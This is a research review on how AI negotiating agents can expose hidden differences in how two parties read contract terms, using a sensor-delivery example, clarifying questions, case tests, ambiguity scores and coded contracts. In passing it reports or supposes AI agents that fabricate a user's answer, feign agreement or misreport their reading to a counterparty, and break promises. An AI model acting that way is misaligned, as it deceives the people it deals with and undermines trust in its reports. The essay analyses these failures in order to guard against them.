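In one example, a table gave a company's operating loss carryforward for both 2018 and 2019, and the user asked for the amount without naming a year. The prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and answered correctly. The prompted model also asked for clarification when it was needed, but its question was as uninformative as "Do we agree on delivery?"

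Without the reward for asking at the right time, about twice as many of the model's questions failed. It often wrote a question and then made up a plausible answer without waiting for the user. A buyer's agent that did this would negotiate based on its own guess about the seller.

### When to ask

Questions lose value as an agent does more work that depends on the answer. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound:

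VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on it and that the agent can't undo. To measure the decline, they gave agents the missing information at fixed points in 84 incomplete tasks, over more than 6,000 runs.

On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks, agents that knew the goal from the start had a success rate of 0.80. The rate was 0.78 for agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through, 0.50 for those that learned it at 30%, and 0.39 for those that learned it at 70%, which was no better than never learning it (0.40). Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly.

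The paper's full results don't support a general rule that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, although its summary includes that warning. On coding tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. The MCP-Atlas figures for goals are also based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

Models that could choose when to ask often asked late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

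A negotiation differs from these tasks because little is irreversible until the parties accept, when much becomes irreversible at once. The buyer's agent could therefore ask about delivery in its last message before accepting and still get most of the benefit. But the agents can't sensibly settle the price until they know what "delivery" means, because getting the sensors to the factory by 11 March may cost the seller more than handing them to a carrier by the 15th. The best time to ask is probably after they have a draft delivery clause and before they agree on $50,000.

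### What changes when the other side is a counterparty

Most of these experiments gave the agent a user who wanted it to succeed and knew the intended answer. Li, Wu and Meng acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user who answers accurately, and they leave noisier human answers to future work. The sensor seller can report only its own reading, not a correct answer, and may have reasons to misreport it. The buyer's agent must then compare the reported reading with the buyer's.

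For example, a seller that means handover might realise what the buyer wants and agree that 16 March would be late, hoping to rely on the contract's wording later. That answer hides a real mismatch. A seller that had meant arrival might see an opportunity and claim that 16 March is fine, which creates a dispute over a term that both sides had read the same way.

Suppose 30% of the sellers that the question would otherwise expose falsely reassure the buyer's agent. The question then exposes 63% of mismatches instead of 90%, and its value falls from $850 to $580. It is still worth asking, but the seller's apparent agreement is much less reassuring, because the chance of a mismatch after it is 0.074/0.874, or about 8.5%, instead of 2.4%. The buyer's agent can reduce this risk by writing the answer into the contract, so that the seller has to accept an explicit date.

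Asking can also weaken the buyer's bargaining position. A seller that hears a question about 16 March may guess that the factory is in a hurry and hold out for a higher price. With the original numbers, the question isn't worth asking if the buyer expects to concede more than $850 because of it. That is only 1.7% of the price, and a buyer with an idle production line might easily concede that much. No experiment seems to have measured how much AI negotiators lose by asking, or how often they answer such questions dishonestly.

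If the agents have already settled the price, the seller may use the question to reopen it. When their readings really did differ, the buyer shouldn't count this as a cost of asking, because the mismatch already existed and would have been more expensive to discover later. But a seller that had always planned for arrival by 11 March could pretend to be surprised and demand another $1,200 for a faster carrier. Asking before the price is settled makes this harder.

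The most informative question may also reveal the most about the buyer. Asking about 12 March exposes every mismatch in the example, but it also gives the seller a strong hint that the buyer's deadline is the 11th. "When would this delivery count as late?" reveals less, but the seller could answer "after 10 days", which would clarify nothing. The buyer's agent could instead ask the same few specific questions in every negotiation, one at a time, whether or not the buyer is in a hurry. The seller would then learn little from being asked.

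## Can agents expose different readings by judging concrete cases?

A case test asks both agents how a term applies to the same concrete situation and compares their answers. For example, the buyer's and seller's agents might each say whether goods that arrive on 16 March are late. The test can expose a difference that neither agent suspects if both answer honestly and their readings conflict on at least one of the cases. Random cases often miss the conflict, so agents should look for cases where the plausible readings give different answers. The evidence comes from simulations, from language models and people judging rules, from software written to a shared standard, and from one small test with two models. None of it comes from agents negotiating a deal.

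### How two agents can certify a term

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues set out the most complete protocol in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*. They draw on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied what speakers mean by a word through the situations in which they would agree to apply it. The protocol has five steps:

1. The agents collect events that both can observe and give each one a fixed public identifier. For the sensor clause, an event could be a shipment with its handover and arrival dates.
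2. For each event, each agent says that the term applies, that it doesn't, or that it has no definite view (a neutral verdict). A ledger that neither side can alter stores the verdicts, so an outsider can check them.
3. The agents count the events on which both gave a definite verdict (k) and those on which their verdicts conflicted (c). The contradiction rate is c/k.
4. From c and k they calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate. They certify the term if this bound is no higher than a chosen threshold, such as 5%, and if k isn't too small a share of the events on which at least one agent had a definite view.
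5. From then on, they base important decisions only on certified terms.

Certificates can go out of date, for example when a company updates its agent's model, so the agents regularly repeat the test on new events and drop any term that fails. To restore a term, one agent adopts the other's reading and they test it again. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest following the agent that has given more definite verdicts, because its usage is better established. They call this only a sketch, and it would suit agents that work together better than agents for a buyer and a seller. If the seller needs $1,200 for a faster carrier, the two sides should bargain over who pays rather than let the number of definite verdicts decide.

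Neutral verdicts also leave a loophole, because an event doesn't count as a contradiction when one agent is definite and the other is neutral. In the simulations described below, both agents had to be definite on only 10% of the events where at least one was. A seller's agent could therefore answer "it depends" to nine cases out of ten and still get the term certified, given enough cases. When a seller's agent answers "it depends", the buyer's agent should ask what it depends on.

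### How many cases are enough

Two agents that agree on 20 cases could still disagree on the next one. To estimate how high the true contradiction rate might be, Schoenegger and colleagues use a standard formula called the Wilson upper bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

where p̂ is the observed rate c/k, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the agents never contradict each other, p̂ is 0 and the formula reduces to

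u = z²/(k + z²) ≈ 2.706/(k + 2.706).

This gives 5.04% for 51 cases and 4.95% for 52, so 52 cases without a contradiction are enough to certify a term at a 5% threshold.

Schoenegger and colleagues present the 95% confidence as a guarantee, but the Wilson bound is only approximate. If the true contradiction rate is exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no contradictions in 52 random cases is

0.95⁵² ≈ 6.9%,

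which is more than the 5% risk of error that the guarantee allows. An exact calculation looks for the smallest k at which 0.95ᵏ is no more than 0.05, and the answer is 59. The same approach gives the number of cases needed when the agents do contradict each other once or twice:

| Contradictions found | Cases needed with the Wilson bound | Cases needed with an exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
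| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |

With an exact method, the true confidence never falls below the stated level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact methods for this reason, although these methods have drawbacks. Here the drawback is having to judge six or seven extra cases, which is little extra work for two pieces of software.

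Random slips increase the number of cases needed. If agents have the same reading but contradict each other 2% of the time through careless answers, they will typically need about 140 cases to pass at a 5% threshold.

The confidence level also applies to each term separately. If six terms all have a true contradiction rate of 5%, and each has a 5% chance of being certified anyway, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will be. Correctly certified terms can also lead to disputes. If a contract has ten independent terms, and the parties would apply each one differently in 5% of situations, there is a 40% chance of at least one dispute.

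### What the protocol achieved in tests

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated pairs of agents that applied six colour terms to 1,000 events. They used 400 events for certification and the other 600 to measure the result, with a 5% threshold. To imitate careless answers, they made 5% of the verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms only | Average number of terms certified |
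|---|---|---|---|
| Same readings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Different readings of some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Unrelated readings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

Where the agents' readings differed, using only certified terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96%. The 96% reduction, which left 1.8% disagreement, was for agents with unrelated readings. Those agents certified no terms in 95 of 100 runs, so both figures can describe only the other five. Certifying nothing was the right outcome, but it left the agents with no shared vocabulary. Even agents with identical readings lost more than a third of their terms to noise and limited samples.

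In another simulation, the researchers changed the meaning of a term partway through. Disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when the agents kept their old certificates. Retesting brought it back to about 2%, but the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5. Renegotiation raised that number to 4.0. Retesting would matter little for a single sensor order completed in two weeks, but could matter for a supply contract that outlasts several versions of each side's model.

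The only test with language models used two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. Schoenegger and colleagues trained each copy on 150 examples with different labels, so that the copies would apply six content-moderation terms differently. Only "benign", with no contradictions, and "sensitive", with 2%, passed the 6% threshold. On 50 new events, disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with those two.

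The 2.6% probably represents only one or two contradictions, because two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons. The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderator would find it hard to work without.

The sensor agents would have a similar problem. They can't stop using "delivered", because they need a term for what the seller has to do. For negotiators, the most useful product of the protocol may therefore be the list of contradictions. Each is a specific situation that the two sides would handle differently, and they can settle it before they sign.

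### Telling disagreement from indecision

Suppose the sensors reach the carrier on Friday 12 March and the factory on Tuesday 16 March. If the buyer's agent judges this late and the seller's agent judges it on time, they read the clause differently. If both say they can't tell, the clause is unclear, but the test hasn't shown that they read it differently.

Dong and colleagues developed a measure called DELTA that separates these situations. They designed it to score how ambiguous a rule is, based on how a group of people or simulated people would apply it to a set of cases. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? If q and q′ are the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rater's judgment is

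x = (q + 1 − q′)/2.

A rater's answer scores 1 if they say the rule clearly permits the action, 0 if they say it clearly prohibits it, and ½ if they say it does neither. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that students can't use AI for their homework. The rule doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course, but it doesn't clearly permit this either.

If x̄ is the average judgment of all raters, the disagreement score for the case is

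d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0, when everyone gives the same clear answer, to 1, when the average is exactly ½. The DELTA score of a rule is the average of d over all the cases. For ℓ raters, d splits exactly into two parts:

d = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²,

where xₖ is the judgment of rater k and s² is the variance of the judgments. The sum measures the indecision of individual raters, and 4s² measures the disagreement between them. With only the buyer's and seller's agents as raters, the possible results look like this:

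| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Indecision | Disagreement | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late (0) | Late (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late (0) | On time (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can't tell (½) | Can't tell (½) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Late (0) | Can't tell (½) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A clause on which both agents are undecided gets the same total score as one on which they flatly contradict each other. Negotiators should therefore look at the disagreement part of the score, since only that part shows that the agents differ. When both agents always give definite answers, the average of the disagreement part over the cases equals the contradiction rate c/k. Unlike that rate, it also counts cases where only one agent is definite.

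Dong and colleagues asked each question only once, so a language model's judgment of ½ might mean that the rule is unclear or that the model reacted to the question's wording. An agent can check by asking again in different words.

### How well simulated raters predict real disagreement

A buyer's agent could use DELTA before it talks to the seller, by simulating a panel of buyers and sellers. To test how realistic such panels are, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on free speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a precise legal test for incitement. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged how each policy applied to 20 real campus controversies. Simulated raters then judged the same cases.

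The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 means they put the policies in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The simulation did better than asking models to rate each policy's ambiguity directly, and better than measuring how concrete the words were. But the correlation is moderate and comes from 20 policies on one subject. The result suggests that a simulated panel can help an agent decide which clauses to raise, but the panel can't show how this particular seller reads them.

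The choice of model may also matter. Dong and colleagues simulated the raters with a light model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and turned off its step-by-step reasoning because reasoning tends to make the answers more alike. A buyer's agent that uses its strongest reasoning model to simulate sellers' responses may therefore underestimate how much those responses vary.

In a separate test, the researchers built a set of 20 policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, to mislead anyone who judges ambiguity by style. Ten policies sounded vague, but two opposing groups would apply them the same way. The other ten sounded precise but depended on an idea that the groups understood differently. DELTA scored the ten policies that the groups agreed on as the ten least ambiguous. Language models that rated the policies directly ranked them in nearly the reverse order, even when the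 researchers instructed the models to imagine concrete situations and consider whether people would disagree about them.

DELTA succeeded here largely because the researchers designed the cases and simulated raters to produce that pattern. The failure of the direct ratings is more informative, because "delivered within 10 days" also sounds precise, and a model that only imagines possible disputes may miss what it would have found by judging actual cases.

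Dong and colleagues tested whether vague wording wins support from opposing groups by letting each side see what it wants in the text. If it does, exposing an ambiguity could lose negotiators a deal. The study covered four online public discussions, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements did not get more cross-group support in any of them, measured by the approval rate in whichever of two opposing groups liked the statement less. In a British experiment in which an AI system drafted statements for divided groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

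These results are correlations, and the participants gave opinions rather than signing contracts. A seller that would refuse to promise arrival by 11 March might well sign the vaguer clause. But the results don't support the idea that vague wording generally brings opponents together.

### Choosing cases on which the readings differ

Suppose the sensor agents test their clause on past shipments, and their readings conflict on only one shipment in 100. A random sample of 52 shipments would contain no conflict 59% of the time, and the clause would then pass. It should pass under the protocol, because the true contradiction rate of 1% is below the 5% threshold.

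But a contradiction rate gives every case equal weight. If a lorry burns out on the way to the factory, a seller that takes "delivered" to mean handover will expect its $50,000, while a buyer that takes it to mean arrival will expect to pay nothing. A sample of past shipments will rarely include such a fire.

The agents can do much better if they start from a list of plausible readings. The sensor clause has at least four, and two well-chosen cases are enough to tell them all apart:

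| Reading | What the seller must do | Handed over Wed 10 March, arrives Tue 16 March | Handed over Fri 12 March, arrives Mon 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, calendar days | Get the sensors to the factory by 11 March | Late | Late |
| Arrival, business days | Get the sensors to the factory by 15 March | Late | On time |
| Handover, calendar days | Give the sensors to a carrier by 11 March | On time | Late |
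| Handover, business days | Give the sensors to a carrier by 15 March | On time | On time |

Each reading produces a different pattern of verdicts, so two agents with different readings from this list must contradict each other on at least one case. The buyer's agent would answer "late" to both cases and the seller's agent "on time" to both. Judging 52 shipments that all arrived by 9 March would not have revealed any difference between them.

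*Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) shows how to automatically find a set of cases that tells different readings apart, when the readings are written in a formal language. Its example is a university rule that "a professor cannot teach colleagues", which GPT-5.2 turned into nine formal versions. Six of these had different consequences. For instance, "colleagues" could mean all other professors, or only those who teach a course together. Three cases were enough to tell the six versions apart.

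If any two of N readings give different verdicts in at least one possible case, the smallest set of cases that tells all the readings apart contains at least log₂N cases, rounded up, and at most N − 1. The lower limit holds because each case has two possible verdicts, so k cases can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns. The upper limit holds because one can always add a case that splits a remaining group of readings, and N − 1 splits separate them all. In Cunha and Macedo's tests, groups of 28 readings needed fewer than nine cases on average, counting only the groups for which the software found the smallest set in time.

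This works only if the list includes the readings that the parties hold. Suppose the seller counts ten calendar days to handover but starts from Wednesday 3 March, when the payment cleared, so its deadline is 13 March. It would answer "on time" to both cases in the table, and the buyer would wrongly conclude that the seller was counting business days from 1 March. The test would still show that the two sides differ, but they could settle the wrong point unless they also asked why they differ.

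### Finding readings that nobody has listed

A language model can help write the cases. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 two versions of a policy and asked for realistic scenarios that comply with one version but violate the other. A buyer's agent could do the same with its own reading of a clause and the reading it expects from a seller. It could also start from the paraphrases and alternative readings that models produce when they check a text for ambiguity.

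Some evidence suggests that looking for disagreement helps find problems in the rules models are meant to follow. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following an instruction and being honest. They then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. All five answers failed the check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of the requests where models' answers differed most. The researchers treat such failures as a sign of problems in the document itself, such as contradictory principles.

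The three models that did the checking also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time, although all three had the full document. Much of the disagreement came from how they interpreted its principles. This document is far more open-ended than a delivery clause, but the result shows that judging cases can expose different readings even among leading 2025 models.

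Software is a closer parallel to the sensor contract, because independent teams often write programs to follow the same text. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, used language models to look for situations that the 5G mobile network standards don't settle. They then tested two independent programs in those situations and found 60 in which the programs behaved differently. For example, one message tells a base station to end some of a device's data sessions. If the message also lists a session that isn't active, one program skips it, while the other disconnects the device completely. The two programs can exchange ordinary messages without trouble until this case comes up.

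Simply asking a strong model to list what a text leaves open didn't work well. When two frontier models searched the 5G standards without a set method, only 46% of their 530 findings were genuine. In many of the others, the models had mistaken deliberate flexibility in the standards for an oversight. Dang and colleagues got better results by making the model work through specific points: when a rule applies, what has to happen, in what order, and whether it must eventually happen. Experts or a review of the two programs' code supported 185 of the 197 findings that one model produced this way.

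The sensor agents could use the same points to generate cases in which the seller ships before the payment clears, only 900 of the 1,000 sensors arrive on time, or the carrier loses the whole shipment.

Both agents should propose cases, because each is likely to miss some. In the 5G study, all three models tested found only 5% to 17% of the gaps, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings. The seller's agent can also propose situations that the buyer wouldn't know about, such as a carrier that doesn't collect on Fridays.

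The list should also include small boundary cases. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise for which models wrote precise specifications in two formal languages. Within each language, the models mostly settled on one interpretation. But when one of the words in the exercise was empty, a case the task description had left open, one language's preferred interpretation required the answer "true" and the other's required "false". A similar boundary case for the sensors would be a lorry that reaches the factory at 11 p.m. on 11 March, after the gates have closed.

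If agents choose cases because they are contentious, they can't use the results to estimate how often disputes will occur. A buyer and seller who contradict each other on both cases in the table above won't necessarily have a dispute over every delivery. DELTA scores have the same limitation, and Dong and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different cases or raters. The agents can use contentious cases to find a difference and a random sample of realistic cases to estimate how often it will matter.

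### What can still go wrong in a negotiation

Agents can agree on what each word in a clause means and still interpret the whole clause differently. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents might pass separate tests on "high" and "risk" but apply "high-risk" differently. In the sensor order, the agents could agree on what counts as delivery and on which days are business days, but not on whether the day of the order is day zero or day one. Testing the whole clause on complete situations avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't show how the clause interacts with others, such as one that lets the seller suspend work until the buyer pays.

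In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that, before signing, agents look for bad outcomes that would satisfy the entire contract. Their example is a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates and destinations to match. An agent that came up with a flight to one city and a hotel in another would show the parties what they had left out. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

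Agents can also give the same verdict for different reasons. For example, 16 March is late whether an agent reads the deadline as 11 March or 15 March. Software may struggle to detect such differences by comparing the agents' explanations. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied committees in which some agents gave an acceptable verdict with corrupted reasoning. A filter that used a language model to compare the meaning of texts caught at most 8% of the corrupted explanations when set to reject 5% of honest ones. Honest explanations varied so much that the corrupted ones didn't stand out. A simpler check of the wording caught 38% to 80%.

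The honest explanations became about 20 times more alike when the researchers required a stricter format. Negotiating agents could similarly state the latest acceptable date and the event that must happen by then, and compare those instead of paragraphs of reasoning.

Dishonest answers are harder to deal with. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents report their real views, and argue that faking agreement throughout a test would take more planning than models were likely to manage. That argument is doubtful for a negotiation, where a seller's agent can fake agreement just by guessing which answer the buyer wants.

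Besides writing the agreed verdicts into the contract, the agents can each commit to their verdicts before seeing the other's, so that neither can copy.

No published experiment seems to have tried this with agents negotiating a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate contracts in ordinary language, but it scores each contract by having Gemini 3.6 Flash translate it into a fixed set of constraints. Each contract therefore gets a single reading, even if the two agents understood it differently. An experiment on case tests could use the same kind of negotiation, ask each agent separately to judge the same few cases just before signing, and count how often their verdicts conflict.

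## Does restating the deal or writing it as code reveal the difference?

Restating a deal can reveal a hidden disagreement if the new version makes each side commit to a detail that the original words left open. Giving a calendar date tied to a named event often does this, while repeating the original words doesn't. The evidence on repetition and paraphrase comes from pilots, hospital staff and patients. In one experiment, language-model agents negotiated contracts that software then enforced, but the experiment measured how well the agents cooperated, not how often they misread a term.

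### Four ways to restate the sensor clause

Suppose the buyer's agent wants to check the term "delivered within 10 days" before it accepts, and the seller's agent answers honestly. The buyer expects the sensors at its factory by 11 March, but the seller plans to hand them to a carrier by 15 March.

| Method | The buyer's agent writes | The seller's agent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Confirming: delivered within 10 days" | "Confirmed" |
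| Paraphrase with synonyms | "So you'll supply them in ten days or less" | "Yes" |
| Paraphrase with an event and a date | "So they'll reach our factory by Thursday 11 March" | "No, we ship by the 15th" |
| Consequences | "If they aren't here on the 12th, we can cancel" | "No, we'd still be on time" |
| Structured data | `arrival_deadline: 2027-03-11` | "We can't accept that field. Our deadline is for handover" |

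Repeating the deal adds no detail, and replacing "deliver" with "supply" makes it no clearer. The other versions reveal the difference because they replace the ambiguous words with something the seller can compare with its own plans.

It's safer to have the seller's agent write the paraphrase. If the buyer's agent writes it, a careless seller's agent can approve it without checking, but if the seller's agent has to describe its own obligation, it must choose between arrival and handover. Language models tend to settle on one meaning when they paraphrase, which helps here because that meaning is probably the agent's reading.

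Listing consequences is close to a case test, except that one side proposes the verdict and the other approves it. It can also raise issues the clause doesn't mention, such as whether the buyer can cancel for lateness.

Whether a structured version reveals the difference depends on which field is used. `delivery_days: 10` is as valid and machine-readable as `arrival_deadline: 2027-03-11`, but it preserves both ambiguities. Even `arrival_deadline` exposes the difference only if the seller's agent checks 11 March against its shipping schedule, instead of accepting any valid date.

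A stronger method is for each agent to fill in the same form before seeing the other's version. The form could have one field for the event that meets the deadline and another for the date. The buyer's agent would enter "arrival" and 11 March, the seller's agent would enter "handover" and 15 March, and a simple program could detect the mismatch. Neither agent would have to suspect a problem, although the form's designer must have thought to include a field for the event.

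### What read-back and teach-back catch

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes, a practice known as read-back. In 1993 Kim Cardosi analysed 48 hours of recordings from American air traffic control centres and found communication errors in fewer than 1% of messages. Hospitals also use read-back on the telephone. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues reported in 2004 that when laboratory staff asked people to repeat urgent test results, 29 of 822 calls (3.5%) contained an error, which the staff could then correct.

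These are mistakes in the words or numbers, such as a wrong altitude or the wrong patient's name. The figures don't include pilots who repeated an instruction perfectly but misunderstood it. That happened in the Tenerife collision described earlier. The controller had given the crew a route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The crew read the route back correctly as the aircraft was starting its takeoff run.

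Doctors also check meaning with a technique called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain instructions in their own words. Kirsten Engel and colleagues (2009) used a similar approach with 140 patients leaving emergency departments. They asked the patients to describe their diagnosis, their treatment, what to do at home and when to come back, then compared the answers with the medical records. They found that 78% of the patients had a poor understanding of at least one of these areas. But the patients noticed their difficulty only 20% of the time, so asking them whether they understood would have missed most of the problems.

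Doctors seldom make this check. Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded doctors' visits with diabetes patients who had trouble reading medical information. The doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of the new concepts they introduced.

Teach-back is easier for a doctor, who knows the right answer, than for a negotiator. Another problem, specific to AI, is that a seller's agent can fluently explain "delivered within 10 days" from the text alone, without consulting the system that books the carriers. Its explanation would then be a poor guide to what the seller will do, so the agent should base its answer on the shipping plan.

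### What happened when agents wrote contracts as code

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces the fullest test of coded contracts between AI agents, a game called CT-Bench. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. One agent has 14 red chips and the other has 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the few green squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing. Each agent has instructions to be selfish.

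On 20 of the 80 boards, neither agent can finish without two chips from the other. Agents can't swap chips directly in the main version of the game, so they promise to pay for a number of each other's later moves, and either can break its promise.

Before the first move, the agents could also negotiate a binding contract in up to eight messages. The researchers compared two ways of recording an agreement about who pays for which squares:

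- For a coded contract, a judge model (Qwen-3-235B) turned the negotiation into JSON, a standard text format made of labelled fields. Each entry named a square, a colour, a giver and a receiver. Both agents saw the JSON and had to accept it. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a giver that couldn't pay scored zero.
- For a natural-language contract, the game kept the whole negotiation as it was. Each time an agent tried to move, the judge model reread the conversation and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

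On the boards where each agent needed the other, both agents finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. These are averages over six models, each playing against a copy of itself.

Wyse and colleagues found that the agents' trouble with natural-language contracts had a cause other than misunderstanding. The agents seem to have relied too heavily on a contract that wasn't enough to get them to the goal. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per agent, but each agent needed two, so they still had to exchange some ordinary promises. With a coded contract, they proposed 3.0 of these arrangements per game and accepted 1.4. With a natural-language contract, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When agents declined to trade, they cited their existing contract as the reason 94% of the time in the natural-language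 games and 74% in the coded ones.

So the gap between 79% and 46% does not measure misreading, but the experiment does not rule misreading out either. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found three errors, all involving a square near one that the contract covered. But the reported error rate leaves out refused moves, and a hidden disagreement would often have led to a refusal, because the agent thought the deal covered a square and the judge did not.

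The comparison also changed more than the format, because only agents with a coded contract got a summary of the deal and a chance to reject it. Giving agents with a natural-language contract a plain-English summary to approve or reject would help separate the effect of the code from that of the extra check.

Coded contracts clearly helped against broken promises. When GPT-4.1 moved first against the weaker Qwen-3-30B without a contract, Qwen broke all 31 of its promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points. With a coded contract, it averaged 54. Automatic transfers are therefore a plausible remedy for the abandoned agreements in the resource game, even if they don't help when the agents have misread a term.

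In one of the published negotiations, the agents caught a mistake by working out what a deal would lead to. An agent running on GPT-4.1 offered to cover its partner's moves onto the squares (2,0) and (3,3). The partner traced its route square by square and found that it would get stuck before (3,1), a red square that the offer left out. It also noticed that (3,3) was green, so the red chip offered for that square would be useless. The two agents corrected the deal before accepting it. They could do this because both saw the same board, whereas the sensor seller can't see the buyer's production schedule.

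### When the translation goes wrong

A person or program that turns a conversation into data can misinterpret it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide two goods between them in free conversation. A simple program searched the messages for the word ACCEPT and for the agreed quantities. In 30 negotiations between copies of a small Llama model, it recorded 27 agreements and three failures.

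Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three failed negotiations. In one, an agent had stated the "agreed-upon allocation" without ever writing ACCEPT. In another, the agent wrote ACCEPT on the same line as the quantities, but the program required the word to be on its own line. Both were real agreements, so the success rate was about 97% instead of 90%. With an earlier version of the program, the measured rate had been 70%.

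In the remaining failure, an agent made a new counter-proposal and added ACCEPT to the same message. A more lenient program might have recorded this as a deal, even though the other side hadn't agreed to the new numbers. In a separate auction test, the program took the first number in a model's answer as its bid, but that number was sometimes the label of a step in the model's reasoning.

In a real purchase, one side's software might therefore record a contract that the other side's software doesn't recognise. The parties would then disagree about whether they had a deal, even if they understood every term alike. Structured messages largely prevent this. In Albayaydh and Zhao's message format, an acceptance must refer to the offer it accepts, and every negotiation that used the format ended in a recorded agreement. But an agent can refer to the right offer and still misunderstand a term in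 it, such as "delivered".

Writing the deal as code can also leave the disagreement hidden. Suppose a program releases the $50,000 as soon as a carrier scans the shipment. The program will follow the seller's reading of the deal every time. If the buyer's agent checked only that the program ran without errors, it may still expect to pay on arrival. To find the difference, it should run the program on an imaginary shipment that a carrier scans on 12 March but the factory never receives.

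### What a valid message leaves open

Agents from different companies increasingly use common protocols, which are rules for how software exchanges messages. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, is one of the main protocols for agents that hand work to each other. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). It standardises messages, tasks, the "artifacts" that tasks produce, and the cards that describe agents.

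In A2A, a task can enter a state called INPUT_REQUIRED, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as the agent needing more input from the user to proceed. The seller's agent could use this state to ask which event counts as delivery. But it has to notice the ambiguity first, and in most of the tests described earlier, models rarely asked about an ambiguous request. A2A also treats agents as opaque to each other, so the buyer's agent can't see the memory or internal plans of the seller's agent and can learn its interpretation only from what it sends.

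*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, distinguishes three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer gives them a shared format, and the semantic layer makes sure that both sides interpret them alike. Most of the protocols had well-developed communication and syntactic layers but little support for clarifying or checking meaning. A2A was among the few exceptions. In the survey's example, an agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" can receive the message intact and in the right format without knowing which Springfield is meant.

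Protocols for shopping and payment have the same gap. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) has an optional field called `latest_fulfillment_time`, described as "Latest fulfillment date", which doesn't settle whether fulfilment means dispatch or arrival. A separate free-text field can help, as in the example "Arrives Dec 12-15 via FedEx", but a seller could fill in the date and leave the text blank. A later draft of the protocol adds the example "Arrives in 4 business days", which specifies arrival and business days but not which day the count starts.

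AP2, a payment protocol that Google developed, deals with authorisation. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent has permission to make a particular purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves that it has permission to pay for it. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed checkout. Altering the checkout would change the hash, so neither side can later substitute different terms unnoticed.

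If the user isn't present, they can approve limits in advance, and software checks the final purchase against those limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* includes limits on the merchants the agent may use and the items it may buy. These limits work well for facts that a program can compare, such as whether the order is for 1,000 sensors from a named seller. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants, and it leaves the contents of the checkout to other protocols.

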